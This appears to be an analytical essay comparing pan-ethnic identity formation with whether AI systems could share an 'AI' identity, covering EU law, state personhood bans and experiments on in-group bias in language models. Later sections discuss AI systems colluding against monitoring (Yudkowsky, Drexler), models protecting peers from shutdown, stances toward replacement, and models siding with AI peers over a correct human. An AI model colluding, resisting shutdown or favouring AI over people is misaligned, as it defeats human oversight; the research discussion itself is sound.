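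The later experiments tested whether a message about shared discrimination could produce this kind of solidarity. *Taking Stock of Solidarity between People of Color* (Pérez, Vicuña and Ramos, 2023) combined five of them, with 3,252 participants in total. Some participants read a short news article about discrimination against another minority. The article briefly mentioned that the participants' own group suffered something similar. Others read about the decline of giant tortoises. Everyone then said how much solidarity they felt with people of color and whether minority groups' problems were too different for the groups to be allies.

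In some experiments, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern participants read that Americans treat another minority as foreigners, as they do the participants' own group. In the others, Black participants read that Latinos are treated as second-class citizens, like many Black people, and Latinos read the same about Black people. Solidarity rose in all five experiments, by 0.175 standard deviations on average. At that effect size, a randomly chosen participant who read about discrimination would express more solidarity than a randomly chosen participant who didn't about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the articles had no effect. The effect was 0.22 for articles about foreignness and 0.13 for articles about inferiority, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

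Support for policies that would help the other minority also rose, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Pérez and colleagues argue that greater solidarity caused this rise, because people who expressed more solidarity were much more likely to support such policies (a correlation of 0.37). But multiplying the 0.175 change in solidarity by that correlation gives a change of only about 0.06 in policy support. Even if the whole correlation were causal, solidarity would account for less than half of the rise.

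The control text about tortoises is a bigger problem. It didn't mention discrimination, so the comparison can't separate the effect of feeling similar to another minority from the effect of reading about racism. The sentence about the reader's own group was a tiny part of the discrimination article, 5 of 246 words in one version. A better control would describe the same hate crimes and leave that sentence out.

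Two experiments published in 2025 repeated the test with 2,692 Black adults and found a larger effect. An article about discrimination against Latinos raised solidarity by about 0.39 standard deviations. The experimenters then showed some participants a second article meant to divide them from Latinos. That article, reprinted in the supplementary materials for *Solidarity Between People of Color*, says that it is "very hard to compare" slavery and its aftermath with the exclusion Latinos face, and that Black Americans have problems other groups don't share.

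The divisive article had little effect on the link between solidarity and support for pro-Latino policies. In the first experiment, among people who hadn't read the article, those at the top of the solidarity scale scored 42 points higher on a 100-point scale of policy support than those at the bottom, other things being equal. Reading the article cut this gap to about 38 points. In the second experiment, it cut the gap from 36 points to 33. Neither reduction was statistically significant on its own. The pooled reduction was 0.07 standard deviations, and it was significant only because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for an effect in one direction. Participants also rated their solidarity before they read the article, so the experiments can't show whether it would have lowered solidarity itself.

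Other messages may divide people more effectively. According to Pérez, unity behind Black Lives Matter breaks down when people sense that the larger group ignores their own group's experiences. Filipino and South Asian complaints about East Asian leadership, and Modood's objection to political blackness, involve the same worry about being overlooked, but arose without prompting from an experimenter. Pérez also describes experiments with Enya Kuo on reactions to the growth of the Latino population. Black participants felt threatened only when the researchers presented this growth as affecting what it means to be American, and Asian participants only when they presented it as lowering the quality of immigrants. Each group reacted to the message that suggested a threat to its own advantage over Latinos.

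Solidarity also seems to depend on party politics. *Solidarity Between People of Color Has Dynamic, Partisan Roots* (Engelhardt, Pérez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the same Asian, Black, Latino and multiracial adults repeatedly before and after the 2024 presidential election. It found that partisanship influenced later solidarity, more strongly near election day, but found no clear evidence that solidarity influenced partisanship. The Democratic Party needs an alliance of minorities to win, and its campaigns give supporters a reason to think of themselves as allies. Posner found a similar pattern in Zambia, where politicians promoted the category that would give them enough votes to win.

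### Separating the label from the grievance

None of these tests shows whether the name or the mistreatment does more to unite people. Tajfel gave the boys in his experiments a group label but no grievance. In Pérez's experiments, everyone saw the label "people of color" when answering the questions, and only the information about discrimination varied. The name "Easterner" is tied to a share of the national budget, so Posner couldn't vary one without the other.

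A direct test would vary both the name and the mistreatment. Korean and Filipino tenants in the same city could read about a landlord who either overcharges them or charges everybody fairly. Each version would refer to the tenants either as "Asians" or as "Koreans and Filipinos". If the name matters by itself, it should bring the tenants closer together even when the landlord is fair. If it mainly helps people see a grievance as shared, it should matter only when he overcharges them. The histories suggest the second result, since a name on a census form did little to bring Mexican Americans together in 1930. But tenants who have lived in the United States for years already know the word "Asian", so even this experiment would measure the effect of reminding them of the category rather than the effect of introducing it.

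It would also provide little evidence about whether the tenants still felt united a year later. Pérez's participants answered within minutes of reading an article, and a message that briefly raises solidarity may not make anyone identify as a person of color. *Testing the Stability and Temporal Order of People of Color Identity*, a separate panel study that Engelhardt, Pérez and colleagues published in July 2026, found that identity was associated with later shifts in solidarity but not the other way around. If that is right, repeated increases in solidarity may not create an identity. It is also unclear whether solidarity makes people act. *Political Solidarity and Political Action Among People of Color*, the Russell Sage Foundation's description of a Pérez project it is funding, treats this as an open question.

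Posner's small survey of the Lakeshore Tonga, another people in Malawi, is the closest thing to a long-run test of a label. The boundary between the country's Northern and Central Regions cuts through their territory but has no basis in their culture. Posner asked 30 Tonga in the north to choose between two candidates for president, a Tonga from the Central Region and a Northerner from a Tumbuka town. Forty-six percent chose the Northerner. When he asked whom they would feel more comfortable marrying, 38 percent chose the Northerner, although 12 of the 15 women preferred a Tonga.

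Thirty people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the northern Tonga had practical reasons to want a president from their own region. But if shared culture determined their choice, nearly all of them should have chosen the Tonga candidate. A boundary drawn by an administrator had divided the loyalties of a people known for its strong culture, though after decades most of them still didn't put their region first.

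## AI systems as one category in law, public speech and training

European Union law puts an email spam filter, a robot arm and a chatbot in one category, "AI system". Of the three, only the chatbot can pick up what people call it, because it runs on a language model, an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. The training text includes laws, news reports and arguments about AI. Hacking's looping effect usually depends on something like this ability to pick up labels, but it is much less clear whether an identity could follow.

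### The European definition

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in Article 3(1), and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements. An AI system runs on a machine, works with some independence from people, and may keep learning after release. It has explicit or implicit objectives. It infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, which can affect physical or digital environments.

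Whether a system meets this definition depends mostly on whether it makes inferences. A spam filter qualifies because it learned from emails that people had labeled, and so does a language model, which learned to predict the next piece of a sentence. An old-fashioned medical program that reasons from rules supplied by doctors also qualifies. A spreadsheet doesn't, and neither does a chess program that scores positions by fixed rules or a forecast that averages last week's temperatures. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on borderline cases.

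Jenkins observed that a category needs only a criterion that the classifier can apply. The Act's category of AI systems is a very clear case, since a spam filter and a robot arm have nothing in common that matters to the law except that they meet the criterion. The Act doesn't treat all AI systems alike. It bans a few uses, puts strict rules on "high-risk" ones and requires openness about some others. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements. The same language model could fall under the strict rules when it ranks job applicants and face no requirements when it suggests recipes.

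The Act also distinguishes AI models by capability. A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and companies that make the most advanced ones have extra obligations because of the models' "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this advanced class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the company can contest that, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission says that only "a handful of companies" make such models.

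All these duties fall on people and organizations, mainly providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines each as a person, public authority, agency or other body. If a bank's credit-scoring system breaks the rules, regulators will pursue the bank or the software company. The Chinese Exclusion Act, by contrast, restricted the people it classified, so they had good reason to notice. With AI systems, companies will respond to the classification, perhaps by redesigning a product so that it falls outside the definition.

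### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws about the legal status of AI. A legal person, such as a human being or a corporation, can have rights and duties, own property and go to court. In 2022 Idaho became the first state to declare that AI cannot be a legal person. Representative Tammy Nichols, who sponsored the bill, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, as Liebman recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). The bill passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), and took effect that July.

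Idaho's statute, which Counsel Stack's *Personhood Status* reproduces from the 2026 code, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". A second sentence protects the personhood of corporations and municipalities that the state already recognized. Utah followed with a longer list in its legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which forbids courts, lawmakers and agencies from recognizing legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water, weather, plants, astronomical objects and several other things.

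An animal rights group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, is challenging Utah's law in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an article in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, who runs an organization called The Harder Problem. Rost also reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list. He counts North Dakota among the states with such a law, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person".

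AI's inclusion in these lists was mostly incidental. The sponsors were reacting to campaigns for the rights of animals and rivers, and Rost writes that in most of the states nobody debated AI as a separate issue. The category in Utah's statute is effectively everything that isn't human, except corporations. Liebman argues that such laws define the person by excluding its "Others", which he lists as the animal, the natural, the artificial and the material. European colonists defined the category of "Orientals" in much the same way.

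Newer bills deal with AI alone. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that, according to FastDemocracy's summary, excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person". The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, including companies that named robots as chief executives and a Wyoming candidate who tried to put a chatbot on the ballot. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March.

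The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes furthest. It covers any software or machine that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, whether it learns from data or follows rules, and whether or not people call it "artificial superintelligence". The bill would declare all of these "nonsentient entities" and bar them from owning property, serving as company directors, bearing liability, or marrying a human or "another AI system". The marriage ban is unusual because it would regulate relationships between AI systems.

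The bill isn't law and may never be. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists it in the Technology and Innovation Committee, chaired by its sponsor, Thad Claggett. In November 2026, Claggett said that none of the AI bills before his committee was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Lawmakers have until mid-December to pass it. After that, someone would have to reintroduce it.

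The sponsors mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software. Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, gave the example of a company that blames a self-driving car's software for a crash. He called AI a tool that deserves no more rights than a hammer, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). Claggett also has a religious reason. He told News From The States that humans bear the image of God and that a synthetic intelligence, however well developed, doesn't (*What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*).

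These laws don't remove any legal status that AI systems had before. Liebman found no court or government that had recognized an AI as a person, except that Saudi Arabia claimed in 2017 to have made a robot named Sophia a citizen, probably as a publicity stunt. But the laws put every present and future AI system in the same legal position, whoever made it. None of them has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science, which is Rost's main complaint. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that some AI system will have "inner experience" within a decade.

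The structural explanation of pan-ethnic identity starts from a shared position of this kind, like that of the Japanese and Punjabi farmers in California. I don't think the comparison with AI systems goes very far, though, because the farmers wanted the land they were barred from owning. A system that doesn't want property or a hearing in court has no grievance about being denied them.

### Rules that separate AI systems

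Other rules divide AI systems by who made them. From January 2027, New York will require developers with revenue of more than $500 million to guard against users building bioweapons or autonomous hacking tools, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. The rule does not cover a small company's model, even if it works in the same way.

Governments also treat AI systems differently by country of origin. In early 2025, Australia, Taiwan and Texas barred the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices, mainly over fears about where the data would go, but still allowed American chatbots. Rules like these work against a single category, at least for the companies, because they could give a developer a reason to stress that its model isn't Chinese, much as Chinese Americans had a reason to wear their wartime buttons.

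### Clankers

People make fewer distinctions among AI systems in ordinary speech. In the summer of 2025, people on TikTok and X took up "clanker" as a mock slur for robots and AI. The word comes from *Star Wars*, where soldiers use it for the droids they fight. People applied it to delivery robots, customer-service bots and ChatGPT, which have little in common except that they aren't human and that someone found them annoying. That July, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona used the word to promote a bill that would let callers ask for a human agent.

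Most of this was joking, but some of the jokes put many people off because they were borrowed from racist jokes about Black Americans. A popular joke is weak evidence of how people think. Experiments give better evidence that people generalize from one AI system to others.

Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung ran thirteen studies with 3,724 participants for *Algorithmic Transference* (2023). Participants learned that either an algorithm or an official had made a mistake in a government service, such as deciding who gets disability benefits. They then judged how likely another algorithm, or another official, was to fail. They generalized more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one official's failure to another official. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to social categorization, because participants saw algorithms as more alike than people.

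Moral judgments seem to spread in a similar way. In *The AI Double Standard*, Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis had participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a person, who did something wrong. In the first experiment, with 720 people, a chatbot's wrongdoing lowered opinions of chatbots in general about as much as a person's lowered opinions of human assistants in general. In the second, with 684 people, the wrongdoer had a name and was described simply as an AI or a human. The effect on opinions of other AIs remained, but the effect on opinions of other humans disappeared. The name apparently led participants to see the human, but not the AI, as an individual.

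People who lump AI systems together may be roughly right about language models, though they may be wrong about spam filters, so this is not necessarily prejudice. Two chatbots on different websites may run on the same model, in which case one's mistake is evidence about the other. Even models from different companies fail alike more often than one might expect. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

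The category can also affect the people outside it. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), by Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray, reports six studies with 3,312 participants. In some, participants who were reminded that robots were taking over human work expressed less prejudice against people of other races and religions, and were more willing to accept them as leaders or relatives by marriage. In a simulated economy, they divided wages more equally between their own group and others. The researchers think robots make people see humanity as a single group, which they call "panhumanism".

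The clearest case so far of the category "robot" creating a wider identity is among humans. I am cautious about the size of the effect because the studies used short reminders followed by questionnaires, much like Pérez's articles about discrimination. Jackson and colleagues also expect automation to worsen prejudice in some circumstances. An autoworker who has lost his job may blame foreigners as well as robots.

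### How the category could reach a model

A language model would have to encounter the category as text, because it has no childhood in which strangers could shout a label at it. This could happen in three obvious ways.

The first is the text that developers train it on, which contains decades of science fiction and newspaper articles about what AI is like. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested whether such text affects how a model behaves. They trained language models from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Models trained on more text about AI behaving badly did worse on a set of test dilemmas. Models trained on more text about AI behaving well chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the baseline model. Further training weakened these effects but did not remove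 them.

This is the closest anyone has come to deliberately producing a looping effect in a language model, because a description of AI in general changed how a particular AI behaved. But the model may have learned only that events in text about an AI usually turn sinister, so the result doesn't show that it regarded itself as a member of a group.

The second way is the system prompt, the developer's instructions given to the model before the user's first message. Many developers begin by telling the model that it is an AI assistant, and some give it a name and an employer. Unlike training, the system prompt can change from one conversation to the next, so it is easy to experiment with. Researchers have told models that they are AI among humans, or that they belong to a particular model family, and compared how the models behaved.

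The third is a document that sets out the character a developer wants its model to have. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on what it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. But it also describes Claude as a new kind of entity that need not resemble humans, the AIs of fiction, or other AI systems, including earlier versions of Claude. It says Claude needn't feel like an outsider to human civilization or see humans and AIs as two opposing camps.

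Under the constitution, Claude should treat the agents it works with (AI systems that act over several steps) much as it would treat colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith. But it should not join other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behavior.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version says the assistant should have no goals beyond those its instructions imply and must not adopt self-preservation as a goal. The assistant also shouldn't claim confidently that it is or isn't conscious. If someone asks it to take sides, it should support the flourishing of humanity over AI.

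The two companies want nearly the same conduct but describe the situation differently. OpenAI accepts that there could be two sides and puts the model on the human one, while Anthropic denies that there need to be sides. I can imagine either wording backfiring. Telling a model which side to take also tells it that there are sides, and a model told to ignore the stereotype of rebellious AI still has the stories in its training data. Training otherwise identical models on each wording would be a useful test, but I don't know of anyone who has done it.

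Insiders' use of a label, one of the four outcomes that apply to human categories, is normally evidence of a shared identity because a Korean American can decline to call herself Asian. Chatbots call themselves AI because developers train them to, so their use of the word is evidence about the developers rather than about an AI identity.

### What would have the identity

A Korean American is one person whichever label she prefers. With a language model it isn't obvious what the "one" is. Several candidates come up in recent work:

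- A single conversation. It has its own memory of what was said, and it ends when the user stops writing. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), looks for the answer around here. He rejects the hardware, because different computers may produce successive replies in the same conversation.
- The trained model, meaning the set of numbers that training produced. Thousands of conversations can run on it at once without any of them knowing about the others.
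- A persona, such as the character called Claude. It can survive from one model to the next, and the same model can also play a pirate if someone asks it to. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that it is safer to think of a chatbot as playing a character than as being one.
- A model family, the models that one developer builds under one name, such as Qwen or Gemma. This is the closest thing to a subgroup in the pan-ethnic cases.

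*The Artificial Self* (2026), by Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's self, and that each gives the AI different incentives. Suppose a company tells an AI that it will be replaced tomorrow. If the AI identifies with the conversation, the replacement makes little difference to it, because the conversation will probably be over by then. If it identifies with the trained model, it will end tomorrow. If it identifies with the persona or the model family, it will continue through its successor.

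Kulveit's earlier paper *The Pando Problem* (2025) compares language models to Pando, an aspen grove in Utah that looks like thousands of trees but shares one root system. He warns against assuming that AI systems come in individuals as animals do. If he is right, the question of a pan-AI identity becomes more complicated. Okamoto and Mora describe the tension between a wide identity and the narrower ones beneath it. For AI systems the narrower identities aren't settled, and a one-sentence system prompt can replace them. That might make the wide category easier to adopt, since it has less to compete with, but it might also mean that nothing lasts long enough to adopt it.

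### One side or many

Some writers on AI risk expect AI systems to end up on the same side. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to be disastrous, makes a version of this prediction in *AGI Ruin* (2022). One popular safety proposal is to set different AI systems against each other, for instance by having one check another's work. He thinks this will fail once the systems are intelligent enough to reason about each other's code, because each could then work out whether the other would keep a bargain, and a group of them could act like a single agent. Humans would be left out because they can't reason reliably about the code of such systems.

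A second argument starts from legal status. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AI systems that have their own goals but no rights. People can shut down or change such a system whenever they like, and it cannot make an enforceable deal with them, so each side does best by striking first. To give AI systems something to lose from a conflict, Salib and Goldstein propose letting them own property and make contracts, which the personhood laws forbid.

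If their argument is right, AI systems with goals that the law frustrates would share a grievance like the one that united tribes against termination. But the argument is based on a game with two players, humans and AI, which treats all AI systems as one side. If AI systems want different things, some might do better by siding with people against the others, as Y Bih Aleo and Nay Luett each sided with a different Vietnamese power.

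Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, takes the opposite view to Yudkowsky in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022). He argues that collusion among capable systems is fragile because a single system can end it by reporting the others. He says people can make it more fragile by using systems with different training, giving them different information, limiting how they communicate and rewarding them for exposing each other's faults.

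I find Drexler persuasive about systems that really differ, but the 60 percent figure for shared errors makes me less sure how many of those there are. A company that saves money by using one model both to do the work and to check it loses most of the protection he describes.

Neither side's argument in this dispute requires AI systems to have a shared identity. Yudkowsky's systems would cooperate without any feeling of belonging together because they can check each other's code, much as Okamoto's garment workers could march together over wages without thinking of themselves as Asian American. Identity would matter more for weaker systems that can't make such checks. Tajfel's schoolboys couldn't verify what the other boys would do either, but they had a label, and many of them seem to have relied on it to predict who would return a favor.

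## AI models told that they are AI among humans

A language model can be told in one sentence of its system prompt that it is an AI and that some of those around it are human. If the broad label "AI" works at all like a pan-ethnic category, the model should treat other AI systems differently from people, perhaps by trusting them more or giving them a larger share of whatever it distributes. Researchers tested versions of both behaviors in 2026. Others have asked whether models judge work differently when it is labeled as an AI's.

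### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room worked for Asch and gave the same wrong answer, and his subjects went along with it about 32 percent of the time. In 1990 Dominic Abrams and colleagues found that subjects conformed 58 percent of the time when the others belonged to their own group, and 8 percent when the others belonged to a different group (an out-group).

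In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted this experiment for 12 language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's lines, multiple-choice exam questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it answered correctly, the researchers asked again in a new conversation, this time listing the answers of seven other participants above the space for the model's own. The researchers had invented these participants and their answers in advance. All seven chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The researchers then counted how often the model switched from its correct answer to the wrong one.

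When the seven peers had no labels, the models did this in 13.3 percent of trials. In another version, the system prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant and that some participants were "AI assistants like you" while others were human. The rate rose to 17.4 percent with seven AI peers and fell to 11.8 percent with seven human peers, though a decrease that small could easily be chance.

Two more versions used narrower labels. In one, the researchers told a Qwen model, for example, that it was among other Qwen models and some GPT models. In the other, they assigned the model to "Group Blue" and said the other participants belonged to Group Blue or Group Green, without explaining what the groups were. They also ran every version a second time, asking the models to reason before answering.

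| Who gave the wrong answer | Model answered at once | Model reasoned first |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled peers | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| AI assistants | 17.4%† | 8.1% |
| Humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Models of its own family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| Models of another family | 6.9%† | 4.7% |
| Its own arbitrary group | 16.4%† | 8.0%† |
| The other arbitrary group | 4.2%† | 4.8%† |

† Differs significantly from the rate with unlabeled peers in the same column.

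The label "AI" therefore made the models lose about four more correct answers in every hundred. Soffer and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons. With a standard correction for the six comparisons in the middle column, the rise with AI peers would still be significant, but the smaller rise with peers from the model's own arbitrary group would not.

The gap between in-group and out-group was smallest when the groups were AIs and humans. Models followed AI majorities 5.6 percentage points more often than human ones, while the gap was 9.5 points between their own family and another, and 12.2 points between Blue and Green. Soffer and colleagues emphasize that AI peers produced the largest rise of the three kinds of in-group, but the three rises are within about a point of each other. If the sentence about being an AI had called up an identity that training had already built, one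 would expect this broad, meaningful category to have a larger effect than a color.

All of these gaps are far smaller than the 50-point gap that Abrams and colleagues found in people, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were so different. The gaps still run in a similar direction, and Soffer and colleagues think they most likely come from the training text, which is full of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders.

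### Who the unlabeled peers were

Models discounted the answers of every out-group except humans. Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers train models to give weight to human input, which may keep the models from discounting a human majority as they do other out-groups. Or the models may have treated the unlabeled participants as people all along, since study participants usually are. In that case the label "human" added no information, which would explain why the rate stayed about the same.

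If the second explanation is right, the 13.3 percent is a second measurement of the rate for human majorities rather than a neutral baseline. Models might then be treating humans as an out-group, and the experiment couldn't show it. The 5.6-point gap between AI and human peers would remain, because it doesn't depend on the unlabeled condition, but we couldn't say whether it came from extra trust in AI systems or reduced trust in people.

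The AI result also has an explanation that doesn't involve belonging. A model may follow AI assistants because it is one, or because its training text suggests that they do well on multiple-choice questions. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the peers' label the same and vary what the model is told about itself. Soffer and colleagues didn't do this with the label "AI". They always told models truthfully that they were AI, to avoid having them play a role.

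In the tests of safety credentials, prompts described some peers as systems that had passed safety training or an audit and others as systems that hadn't. When the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, models followed a wrong majority 19.6 percent of the time if the majority held the credential and 6.2 percent if it didn't. The gap widened to 23.5 versus 2.9 percent when the model was described as holding the credential too, and narrowed to 18.9 versus 11.8 percent when it was described as lacking it. Reputation evidently mattered more than membership, since even models without the credential followed the credentialed majority more often, but membership mattered too. The label "AI assistant" could easily carry some reputation on a science quiz. The color labels carried none, so they are better evidence that models respond to membership itself.

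### A single dissenter

When one other person gave the right answer, conformity among Asch's subjects fell from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. With an unlabeled dissenter, the language models on average still followed the other six about as often as they had followed all seven.

Models followed AI peers who gave the wrong answer slightly more often when a human dissented. They did so in 20.0 percent of trials when six AI peers were wrong and one human was right, compared with 17.4 percent when all seven peers were AI. Soffer and colleagues worry about a workplace where several AI reviewers approve a change, a human reviewer objects, and an AI agent decides which comments to act on. The objection might make the agent more likely to follow the AI reviewers when they are wrong.

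This doesn't seem to be hostility to humans in particular, because a correct answer from the other color group or from another model family backfired more than one from a human did. This may be because a single outsider makes the division into groups more noticeable, so the model leans further toward its own side. When the models reasoned first, a human dissenter instead lowered conformity to an AI majority, from 8.1 to 6.9 percent.

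### When models reason first

Reasoning removed most of the effects of identity. It halved conformity to unlabeled peers, and then neither the "AI" nor the "human" label made a significant difference. Only the colors still had a small effect in both directions.

This affects how far the results apply to the AI systems most people now use. The twelve models are small or medium-sized by current standards, and most date from 2024, whereas the leading models of 2026 usually reason before they answer a hard question. Larger models also conformed less, mainly because the questions were easier for them. But Soffer and colleagues point out that companies often limit reasoning to save money, which would bring the effects back. They also cite research showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, so a model may have responded to a label it never mentions.

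### Students dividing points

Tajfel's original experiment measured how boys divided money. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with 64 agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers gave each agent a profile as a pupil at the same boarding school and divided the pupils at random into two groups. An agent then split points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. The researchers told it only which group each pupil was in.

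In one table, column 7, in the middle, gave both pupils 12 points, while column 1 gave 18 to the pupil in the agent's own group and 6 to the other. In a harsher table, column 1 gave the pupil in the agent's own group 19 points and took 14 away from the other. Lower column numbers therefore mean more favoritism. The agents also divided points between two pupils from the same group, which showed how they chose when they could not favor one group over another.

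| Cost to the other pupil of favoring one's own | Both pupils from one group | One pupil from each group | One from each, with the other group human |
|---|---|---|---|
| About twice the gain | 6.7 to 6.8 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal to the gain | 6.8 to 6.9 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half the gain | 6.5 to 6.8 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents stayed close to the middle column when both pupils came from the same group, but clearly favored their own group when there was one pupil from each. The average of 4.17 in the second row is close to the column that gives 15 points to the agent's own side and 9 to the other. One agent chose the middle column both for two members of its own group and for two members of the other, explaining each time that this was fair. When there was one of each, it took 14 points from the outsider to support its own side. The agents kept notes on earlier rounds, and their favoritism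 grew as the rounds went on.

The favoritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues think the model has learned a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only when an agent believes it is dealing with a person. In further tests, they led agents to doubt that they were dealing with people, and the favoritism came back.

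The paper's title overstates these results. An agent that gives fewer points to a person because it mistakes the person for another program isn't siding with AI against people, though the person still loses the points. The in-group was also never AI as a whole. The profiles described the agents as schoolchildren, and the favoritism appeared between two groups of agents. The agents were fair in the version with a human group, which came closest to a contest between AI and humans.

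Agents may have favored their own group because they expected its members to favor them in return, an objection also raised against Tajfel's experiment. The instructions told each agent that its final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it. Wang and colleagues didn't run a version with fixed payments, which had removed the favoritism when people were tested. They also used only one underlying model, so their 64 agents are closer to one subject asked many times than to 64 separate subjects.

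### When the label counts against an AI

If models identified with AI in general, they should favor it across many kinds of tasks. But when they judge writing, they tend to be biased against passages labeled as AI-written. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had people and AI models compare human and AI-written passages for literary style. When the labels were correct, the models picked the AI-written passage only 29.8 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for human judges. The original labels named GPT-4 and the French writer Raymond Queneau, whose greater prestige could have explained the bias, but it was about as large when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

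More recent models show a much weaker version of this. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave the same documents to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon under different filenames, some naming a person and some naming a chatbot. In his second study, which used only documents written by AI, each model scored them between 0.11 and 0.13 points lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the filename named a chatbot. His first study used four texts he had written himself. Compared with a plain filename or Popov's own first name, a chatbot's name lowered the scores from the OpenAI and Google models but raised Claude's overall, although Claude scored one of the four texts lower. Differences this small would rarely matter to a single author, though they could decide a close ranking.

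The direction of the bias can also depend on how researchers ask. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) asked eight models from 2024 how much they would trust an algorithm or a human expert with 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. On a scale from 1 to 100, the models rated the human between 5 and 31 points higher on average. They trusted the algorithm even less when it was called an "LLM agent", a description that fits the models themselves.

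The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from the human and ten from the algorithm, and asked which one they would bet on. Most of the models now favored the algorithm, often even when it had been right five times and the human nine. When Bo and colleagues repeated the study in January 2026 with newer models, the gap in stated trust had nearly closed, and the models were much better at picking the predictor with the stronger record.

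Models seem to adopt whatever people associate with AI in a given setting. People often think of AI as good at quizzes and predictions but poor at literature, and the models' choices roughly follow that view. Loyalty to a group would not vary by subject in this way. For example, a Korean American who feels a linked fate with other Asian Americans still feels it when the subject changes from mathematics to poetry.

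### Linked fate and lasting identity

None of these experiments measured linked fate, which would require a model to connect other systems' treatment with its own, as American Indian tribes did when they opposed the termination of other tribes. Nothing happened to the other AI systems in the experiments, and the models had no stake in whether a quiz answer was right. A better test might be to tell a model about a rule that restricts other developers' systems but exempts its own, and see whether its decisions change.

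The closest evidence comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, which reports that models from several developers sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked. The researchers leave the reason open. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes them as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". Models with a general aversion to harm should protect a person at least as well as another model, while models acting from solidarity should favor AI systems.

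The experiments also provide little evidence about a lasting identity. In Soffer and colleagues' study, every trial was a new conversation with nothing carried over from earlier ones, and the group existed only as one sentence in the prompt and a label beside each answer. When the researchers moved the models from Group Blue to Group Green, the models favored Green instead, and the results otherwise barely changed. Soffer and colleagues say they don't know whether the sentence produces anything like a person's sense of belonging to a group, or just an association between a label and an expected answer.

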